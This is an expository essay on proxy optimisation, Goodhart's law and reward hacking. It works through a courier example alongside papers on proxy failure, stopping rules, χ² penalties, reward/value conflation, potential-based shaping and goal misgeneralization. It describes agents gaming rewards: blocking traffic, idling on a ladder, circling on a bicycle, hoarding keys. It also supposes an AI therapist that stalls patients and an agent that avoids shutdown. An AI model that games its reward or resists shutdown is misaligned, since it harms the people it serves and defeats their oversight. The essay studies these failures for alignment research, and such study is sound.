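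Suppose the courier's first subtask is to reach the ring road and her second is to follow it to the customer. The north junction is 5 minutes away, and the drive from there takes 40 minutes. The south junction is 9 minutes away, and the drive from there takes 25. A road through the town centre takes 30 minutes and does not meet the ring road.

| | Route | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all | Town centre | 30 |
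| Hierarchically optimal | South junction | 34 |
| Recursively optimal | North junction | 45 |

Requiring the ring road adds 4 minutes. The other 11 come from solving the first subtask as quickly as possible, without considering what follows.

Dietterich accepts this weaker property because it lets the program solve each subtask without taking into account what the subtask is for. A courier who has learned the quickest way to the ring road can use it for every customer. To save the 11 minutes, she would have to consider the rest of the drive when choosing a junction, and the best junction would then depend on the customer. Reusing subtasks makes most sense when the way each one ends has little effect on the rest of the task.

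### Proxies that leave something out

Taking the ring road is a yes-or-no proxy, but many proxies are quantities that leave out part of what matters. For example, a university department might count its publications because it can't easily measure how significant they are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this with a human and a robot. The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, and her utility rises with every one of them. So does a cost function, which limits the feasible states, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with every attribute it contains but leaves out at least one. (Proxies that reward a step towards the goal, which Marklund and colleagues study, raise a different problem.)

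The first theorem is that if the robot's path settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose a missing attribute were above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy contains. This would increase the proxy, so the path could not have settled at that state.

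Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total utility rose at first, levelled off, and then fell below its starting point. This happened whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

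An attribute's minimum may be harmless, so the first theorem alone doesn't show that the human ends up worse off. A second theorem adds a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. Under this condition, the robot's path ends below any given level of utility, as long as some missing attribute can fall far enough.

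Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition doesn't capture what goes wrong. His main example has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. The best state has x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, with a utility of 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is 0 and x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25, so true utility ends at 4.25 wherever the optimiser starts. The table also shows the intermediate states if the optimiser leaves y unchanged until the limit forces it to reduce y.

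| Starting state | Utility at the start | Highest utility on the way | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy does harm starting from (3, 3) but slightly improves things starting from (2, 2), because y is already low there and can't fall below 0. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to predict harm.

Neth thinks Compactness is also too strong, because it fails for every utility function with a lower limit. For example, we could replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser would follow the same path and miss the same better states, but Compactness would no longer hold.

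He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** Some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state, and Actual Balance implies that doing so leads to a state worse than the present one. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the optimiser starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because utility there is 6 and no state with y = 0 has utility above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

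Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that the missing features end up at their minimum, and the condition is that this would be worse than the present. But people can check the condition before they adopt a proxy. The department can ask whether any number of papers would make up for all of them being worthless, which is easier to answer than a question about compact sets.

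Neth also measures how much utility is lost by maximizing a proxy. The *ideal loss* is the best attainable utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Measuring y and aiming at x + y would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 in utility. The *actual loss* is the utility at the starting point minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

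Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy over time. At each stage, the human works out how much utility each attribute adds per unit of resources, and gives the robot a proxy containing only the attributes with the highest and lowest values. This process leads to the best state if the robot holds everything else constant and the model meets some further conditions. Neth objects that it requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers pursuing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires much less information, but harm can be slow to appear and may have causes other than the proxy. In his example, an optimiser that stopped at the right moment would do better than one that never started, even when starting from (3, 3).

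### Why precision falls once someone pursues the proxy

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes briefly. Each can make a proxy's precision lower in use than it was in the records.

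*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some error, because choosing the highest score favours outcomes with large errors. Suppose the courier's navigation program estimates how many minutes each route saves compared with the average. If the true savings and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a route that seems to save 20 minutes really saves 10 on average. The courier can correct for this by halving every estimate, and the route with the highest estimate is still her best choice.

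*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads to outcomes unlike any that people had in mind when they chose the proxy. Roads with higher speed limits are usually quicker, but the road with the highest limit may be a motorway with no exit near the customer. Halving the estimates doesn't help here, because the usual relationship between speed limit and travel time no longer holds.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. The courier's coffee is an example, since buying one doesn't clear the roads. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training language models. If informative answers are both longer and better, a program that learns to score answers may reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

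*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when an agent manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure it because the models of 2022 weren't capable of such manipulation, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

The harm from errors depends largely on how often very large ones occur. Suppose the true saving is 0 minutes on 90% of routes, 10 on 9% and 20 on 1%, and the program is right about all but one route in a thousand, where it misreads the map and overestimates the saving by 60 minutes. These mistakes are equally likely on good and bad routes.

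| Routes the courier considers | Average true saving |
|---|---|
| All | 1.1 minutes |
| Estimated saving of at least 10 | 10.9 minutes |
| Estimated saving of at least 20 | 18.3 minutes |
| Estimated saving of at least 60 | 1.1 minutes |

Moderate selection works very well. But only a misreading can produce an estimate of 60 minutes, so a courier who insists on that estimate does no better than by choosing at random.

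Some alignment researchers have proved a general version of this for a proxy that equals the goal V plus an independent error. The error has a *heavy tail* if, roughly, extreme values are more common than under an exponential distribution. If the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's, selecting ever more strongly for the proxy returns the average of V to its level without selection. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as with a normal distribution, the average of V keeps rising for as long as V can rise.

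Independence is a strong assumption, because errors in judging a plan are often largest when the plan is designed to mislead the judge. The favorable result for light tails also depends on independence. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, stronger selection raises the average of V without limit. Removing the error whenever V is more than 1 away from its average makes the proxy more accurate. But very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors on ordinary outcomes, and selection can't raise the average of V by more than about 1.

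In the courier's example, strong selection is useless but not harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, optimising the measure harms the goal. The paper proves that the form also depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

### When no proxy is completely safe

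In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can do better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy that does better on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair, since cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is safe even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen. But this holds only if the robot must either clean a room or not. If it can also toss a coin to decide whether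 to clean the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because doing only that has an expected score of 0.5 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If all policies are available, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy increases one expected reward and decreases the other. Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible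 on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

With a finite list of policies, there may be no policy at the point where the rankings would reverse. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that their proof also requires that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents with the right goal but an inaccurate model of the world. On large sets of policies, any two models that rank policies differently will rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one model makes every policy equally good. So a courier with a slightly wrong map can't avoid the problem by aiming at the deadline itself.

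These results show only that a proxy could mislead. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning program would ever move between the two. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict. They also note that some reversals are harmless. A robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident, so it doesn't matter that its proxy gives no credit for that.

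### Stopping in time

If the proxy can't be perfect, its user can limit how hard the agent pursues it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) first measured how often pursuing a proxy harder lowers the true reward. They generated many small environments, such as grids and trees, with random true rewards and proxies of varying accuracy, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose at first and then fell. These proxies weren't designed for a purpose, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real ones fail.

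They then derived a rule for when to stop. Treat the two rewards as directions, and suppose we know that the angle between them is at most θ. At first the agent can move straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90°. When it reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and move along the edge. If its path is now at an angle φ to the proxy, it could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward. Once this exceeds 90°, the next step may lower the true reward. This happens when

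cos φ < sin θ

Here cos φ is the rate at which the proxy is rising, divided by the fastest possible rate. The agent can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward. If θ is 30°, the agent should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half the fastest possible rate.

The same geometry applies to Neth's example. The angle between x and x + y is 45°, and sin 45° is about 0.71. x rises at the full rate until the optimiser reaches the limit. At the limit, the rate falls to 0.55 on the path from (3, 3) and to 0.24 on the path from (2, 2). Both rates are below 0.71, so the rule stops both optimisers there, with utilities of 6.58 and 6, each the highest on its path.

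In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented a fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This is because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could start to fall. The rule also needs a bound on the angle, and if the true angle is larger than the bound, it may stop too late to prevent a fall. It is therefore most suitable where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

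### Staying close to what people have checked

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that a designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as the way people normally drive, and picks a proxy that correlates with the true goal under that behaviour. They call this behaviour the *base policy*, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy gets.

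In one simulation, a program controls a few cars among many human drivers, and its proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journeys. To maximise average speed, the program used its cars to block a slip road, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the drivers behind those cars waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation was based on driving that didn't include such cases.

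The remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. To measure how far it strays, take each state and action the new policy visits, divide how often it goes there by how often the base policy does, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. This is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if the new policy never does anything the base policy never does,

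gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation under it.

Suppose the courier's base policy is to pick one of the twenty routes on her map at random. The correlation between taking the ring road and arriving in time is then only about 0.115. If she switches to picking one of the five ring-road routes at random, she takes each of them four times as often as under the base policy, so χ² is 3. The formula guarantees that she arrives in time at least 55% of the time, and she actually does so 60% of the time. But she would score just as well on the proxy by taking the same ring-road route every day, and if that were one of the two slow ones, she would always be late. She would be taking that route twenty times as often as under the base policy, so χ² would be 19 and the formula would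 guarantee nothing.

In practice, the agent maximises the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). For the courier, λ is about 0.43. Spreading her trips over all five ring-road routes scores 0.255, the original policy scores 0.25, and taking one route every day scores −0.87. The penalty keeps her precision at 0.6 by stopping her from singling out an unrepresentative ring-road route.

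Developers of language models already use a related penalty when they train a model on a learned measure of human preferences. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises extreme departures less, and it compares the actions the two policies choose, not the states they reach. Comparing actions can miss large differences in states when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

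Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Higher scores are better, and each is the median true reward from five training runs.

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
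| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to worse results than the base policy. The χ² penalty improved on the base policy every time, but the KL penalty hardly helped in the pandemic and glucose simulations. (For a language model that gives single replies, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent.) However, the table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer with only the proxy couldn't choose it that way. The formula for λ avoids this problem if the designer can estimate r.

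The theorem lets a designer avoid doing worse than the base policy, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The penalty also discourages whatever the base policy rarely does, and the theorem doesn't apply to a policy that does something the base policy never does, however good the results. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty raised the score from −12.26 to −11.17, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. The penalty is most useful when the base policy is already competent enough that it sometimes reaches most of the outcomes worth having.

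## Rewarding a means without turning it into an end

Suppose the dispatcher notices that mornings on the ring road usually go well, and starts paying the courier for every minute she spends there. If he pays enough, she will drive round it all day and never deliver anything. He still pays for deliveries, so unlike the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, he hasn't left anything he cares about out of her pay. But he now pays for each delivery twice, once when it happens and once in advance, for being on the road that leads to it.

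Marklund and colleagues call this the *conflation* of reward and value. Let r be the true reward of each state and V* its value under the best policy. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if there are constants c > 0 and k, and a number β above 0 and no greater than 1, such that

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

The number β is the degree of conflation. The definition includes the constants because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. It assumes that V* isn't a rescaled copy of r, since mixing the two would then do no harm.

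### A courier who never delivers

Their main example has three states, which fit the courier's job quite well.

- **The depot** has a reward of 0. If she tries to set out, she gets onto the ring road with probability ε at each step. Otherwise she is still at the depot, perhaps because no order has come in.
- **The ring road** has a reward of −1. She can stay on it or go to the customer.
- **The customer's door** has a reward of M. Whatever she does there, she is back at the depot one step later.

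Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them at the depot. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, so she averages 19/102, or about 0.19 a step. Waiting at the depot forever averages 0 a step, and staying on the ring road forever averages −1, the worst possible average.

If the reward on the ring road changes from −1 to 1 and the others stay the same, round trips earn 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while driving round the ring road earns 1 a step. The courier who maximises this proxy therefore stays on the ring road, where her true reward is −1 a step. Any ring-road reward above about 0.2 has the same effect, even though a delivery still earns 20, because she can collect the ring-road reward at every step but the delivery reward at most once every 102 steps.

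Relative to the depot, the ring road has a value of 18.6 and the customer's door a value of 19.8. The two values are close because the door is only one step from the ring road. Mixing a small share of these values into the reward therefore makes the ring road attractive enough that she stops delivering. With the numbers above, this happens once β exceeds 0.061. The reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10. The threshold depends on how soon she can earn the delivery reward again.

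| Average wait at the depot | Conflation that keeps her on the ring road |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | above 5% |
| 100 steps | above 6% |
| 10 steps | above 17% |
| 2 steps | above 63% |
| 1 step | none |

If she never has to wait for an order, even complete conflation is harmless. Making deliveries more valuable lowers the level of conflation at which she stops delivering, because the value of the ring road rises with the value of the delivery while the cost of driving on it stays at 1. When M is 1,000 and the average wait is 100 steps, she stops delivering at just over 1%.

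Theorem 1 states the general result for this example. If the degree of conflation is always at least some β* above 0, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1. The proof in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues takes M above 9/β*² and ε below β*/3. These bounds are conservative. For a β* of 0.1 they require M above 900, but we have just seen that 20 can be enough.

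Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment sensitive to conflation. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit as often as it likes but whose reward is well below average. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and leave a general one to future work. They also think their definition is too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. The example is best read as proof that a small error *can* have the worst possible result, not as evidence of how often this happens.

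### Learning the error from people's choices

A common way of learning rewards from people can produce such a reward without anyone writing it by hand. A person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program then searches for the rewards that best explain these choices, on the assumption that the choices depend only on the rewards earned within each clip.

But people also care about what is likely to happen after a clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach treasure in the corner of a grid. If two clips both end before the robot gets there, the program treats the person as having no preference. A real person would choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure.

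To model this, Marklund and colleagues assume that people score a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Suppose somebody compares a clip in which the courier stays on the ring road with one in which she gets from there to the door. The delivery clip scores 1.2 higher, so on the usual logistic model of choice the person prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 0.77. From this probability, the program estimates that the *rewards* differ by 1.2, when they actually differ by 21.

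Theorem 2 extends this to every state. If the clips in each pair last one step and start from the same state, if the comparisons link all the states together, and if the program has unlimited data, then the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. That is complete conflation. Theorem 3 applies the result to the three-state example and finds that the agent ends up with a true reward of −1 whenever

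M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

When ε is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The trip is worth making only if a delivery is worth more than 1, so the learned reward goes wrong in almost every case where the courier should deliver.

These theorems assume that people judge value perfectly and that the clips are as short as possible. Longer clips contain more of the real rewards, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues still expect harm, because even a slight mixture can cause it.

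One repair is to give the program a better model of how people choose. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model that learns a reward function and a value function together and scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. One-step comparisons from a shared state can't separate reward from value by themselves, because the shared state's reward cancels and only the final values remain. The program would need longer clips or knowledge of how the states lead to one another. Even then, Marklund and colleagues think perfect separation may be too difficult.

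Some evidence suggests that the problem occurs in practice. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key needed to finish the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. That rung is easy to reach and the agent can remain on it indefinitely, while finishing the level ends the game and all further reward. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes did jump and miss, which suggests that the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching him. Marklund and colleagues regard rewarding near misses as a separate fault.

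Their more serious examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. In real treatment, this is a step towards resisting for longer. But a cured patient leaves, which ends the reward, so a therapist that maximises the learned reward might keep asking the patient to resist for one minute at a time and never build up to ten.

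Conflation could even give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown when its user's goal is for it to shut down. The user values the steps that lead to shutdown, so the agent learns a reward for those steps, which it can receive only while it is running. It would therefore stay on to keep preparing for shutdown, much as Omohundro's chess robot stays on to play chess.

### Paying for progress

It is sometimes useful to reward a means. An agent that gets no reward until it completes a long task may take a very long time to succeed even once, and rewards along the way can shorten that time for the same reason that subgoals help limited planners. Biologists make a similar point about evolution, noting that people want food and play for their own sake, although these matter to genetic fitness only indirectly.

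Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report a classic failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their description of circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, the agent earned a reward while approaching the goal and received no penalty while moving away.

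Suppose each lap brings the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 40 metres further away. It can earn 40 points a lap forever if it gets one point for each metre it moves closer. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, its total for each lap would be zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

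γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which each step of delay reduces the worth of a reward. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the process never ends and the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as T grows. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state and is unaffected by its actions. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

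The cancellation works even for an agent that tries to stay at the means forever. Suppose γ is 0.9, the ring road has a potential of 10 and the depot has a potential of 0. Getting onto the ring road from the depot earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and each further step there earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If she never leaves, these losses, discounted to the moment she arrives, total 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which cancels the whole bonus.

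Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward without discounting, and the same argument works there. With γ equal to 1, the extra rewards over T steps add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). That total is bounded, so its average per step goes to 0 as T grows.

The potential can even be V*. The courier then receives 18.6 for getting onto the ring road, 1.2 for going from there to the customer, and −19.8 for returning to the depot. These rewards add up to 0. The table gives average rewards per step for M = 20 and ε = 0.01, with values measured relative to the depot.

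| What she is paid | Keeps delivering | Stays on the ring road | Stays at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 | 0 |
| True reward, but 1 on the ring road | 0.21 | 1 | 0 |
| True reward plus V* | 0.56 | 17.6 | 0 |
| True reward plus the *change* in V* | 0.19 | −1 | 0 |

Adding V* to the reward is conflation with a β of 1/2, and it makes the worst policy look by far the best. Adding the change in V* instead uses the same information about which states are promising, but leaves all three averages unchanged.

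The change in V* also makes learning easier. At every state, the best action now has an expected immediate reward of 0.19, while staying on the ring road has −1 and staying at the depot has 0. A courier who looks only one step ahead can therefore choose correctly. With a rougher potential she would have to look further ahead, but the best policy would not change.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why such a bonus can help without doing lasting harm. Many learning programs estimate how good each action is in each state and correct the estimates with experience. Wiewiora proves that such a program makes the same corrections whether it receives the bonus or uses the potentials to set its initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which later experience can correct.

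If the task ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) no longer disappears, and the agent may have a reason to finish in a state with a high potential. Giving every final state a potential of 0 prevents this. The designer still needs a true reward for the goal, because if the agent were rewarded only for changes in potential, every policy would get the same total reward.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the reward other than a bonus of this form or a rescaling may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Other bonuses can be safe in particular environments. For example, the reward of 1 on the ring road would do no harm if the courier were unable to stay there.

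A reward with nearly the right form may not be enough. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the best action available, and a reward equal to the advantage preserves the best policy. Adding the change in V* to the courier's true reward gives the advantage plus a constant. But Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that when a learned reward only approximated the advantage, agents trained on it did badly in a set of tasks. An error in the *potential* is harmless because it cancels along the path, but errors in a reward learned directly needn't cancel, and an agent may find a loop where they add up in its favour.

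### Collecting keys that open nothing

An agent can also come to pursue a means as an end when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained in mazes with keys and chests. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well.

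The researchers then put the agent in mazes with more keys than chests. It went out of its way to collect keys it could never use, and only then opened the last chests. These mazes apply one step of the procedure for testing means, since they keep the keys as easy to get as before but make the surplus ones useless. The agent still went after the surplus keys, so it was no longer collecting keys only to open chests. It may have valued keys for their own sake, or followed a habit that training had never given it a reason to drop.

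Potential-based shaping can't fix this, because the reward was not at fault. The training mazes didn't distinguish an agent that pursued open chests from one that pursued keys, so later work has tried changing the mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) found that training on randomly drawn grid worlds again produced agents that pursued a proxy. Methods that search for worlds where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy they were designed to find. This makes sense for the key collector, which falls furthest short in mazes with many spare keys.

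### Subgoals that come with constraints

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that a subgoal comes with an unstated constraint not to make the other steps harder, and that this constraint is also lost when a means becomes an end. They imagine a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if he has to go out for cocoa powder first, he minds very much if the oven melts while he is away, or if he breaks the eggs in his hurry.

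The value of having cocoa is much lower if the eggs are broken, but a fixed bonus for having it stays the same. Similarly, getting into the car has little value for someone who has locked his wallet in the house.

The constraints become broader when the agent doesn't know what it will need next. Wentworth and Lorell describe a chef whose final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. She doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools while she makes today's cake. Other chefs work there too, so she puts the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for nearly every dish, so she keeps them free for everyone, whereas a chef whose final goal was the cake might grab all of them.

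This resembles what AI safety researchers call *corrigibility*, which roughly means that an agent lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest building an agent with no final goal. It would pursue only the kind of goal that comes with constraints, and it would avoid interfering with whatever most other goals require. To investigate this, they propose that theorists split a class of problems into subproblems and work out whether the same constraints keep appearing. They also propose that experimenters train a system to work on shared tasks alongside other systems, including copies of itself.

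In the comments, one critic agrees that a sensible planner wouldn't build parts that resist correction, but doubts that this helps much. The critic argues that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal, and would do so without any special theory of subgoals. An agent that served only convergent subgoals might fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, and have no reason to respect anyone with different final goals. A defender of the proposal replies that the constraints forbid this wherever it would interfere with a wide range of other goals, and that the agent would leave any batteries it did build available for others to use.

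That reply depends on which goals the range includes. As another commenter points out, the constraints that keep a kitchen usable for chefs do very little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. People want many particular things that few other possible agents would need, and a rule against disturbing common requirements doesn't protect these things.

A more practical objection is that constraints tend to be either too strict or too easy to evade. For example, a rule that every action must be reversible would forbid cracking an egg, while a looser rule might let a clever agent get around it. The critic would prefer an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, and asks the person in charge before doing anything less reversible. But an agent that serves no one in particular has nobody to ask. The proposal's defenders say they don't expect hard constraints either,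 and are open to something more like penalizing an agent for whatever it makes harder for others. Such penalties may be very difficult to calculate when the agent has to deal with an entire society.

Other commenters doubt that the constraints would hold in a conflict. An agent with an opponent has to protect its subgoals from sabotage, and one that could overpower everyone else would have little reason to leave resources free for them. Even cooperative goals sometimes require disrupting other people's work, as when a head chef closes the restaurant for building work and the other chefs can't cook.

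Wentworth and Lorell's description of subgoals seems right, but it doesn't support removing the final goal. The baker protects his eggs because he wants a cake. He can list the things to protect by checking what the cake needs, and he can update the list if the recipe changes. An agent without a final goal couldn't check its plans this way. It would need a ready-made list of what to leave alone, and so far nobody has shown how to write one.

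## Defining a convergent goal when the final goal is unknown

Suppose the courier now gets her orders in a sealed envelope, and the dispatcher has to decide whether to fill her tank without knowing where she is going. For any one destination, he can work out how much a full tank raises her chance of arriving. To say that it helps with *most* destinations, he also has to decide how much weight to give each one.

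An agent's possible goals don't form a finite list, so we can't define "most goals" by counting. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. To say that a subgoal is useful for "most goals", we therefore need a probability distribution over goals, and whether the claim is true can depend on which distribution we choose.

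### Swapping the utilities around

One way to avoid choosing a full distribution is *relabelling*, which takes any list of utilities and assigns them to the outcomes in every possible order. Suppose a left turn lets the courier go on to either town A or town B, while a right turn leads only to town C. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 can be assigned to the three towns in six ways. C gets the 1 in two of them, so turning right is best in two and turning left is best in four. The same count holds for any three different utilities, so two-thirds of the relabelled goals favour turning left, however much the courier cares about each town.

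Alexander Turner and colleagues use this measure in their theorems about Markov decision processes, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One option does at least as well as another for "most" goals if at least as many relabellings favour the first as favour the second. Thorstad has two objections to drawing conclusions about behaviour from such counts.

Thorstad's first objection is that an agent pursues the utilities it has, not rearrangements of them. If an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would have kept it running. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have had the rearranged utilities, so that a developer who trained many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds it hard to assess whether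 this is true, because it depends on how training produces goals, and rearranging the utilities gives no information about that.

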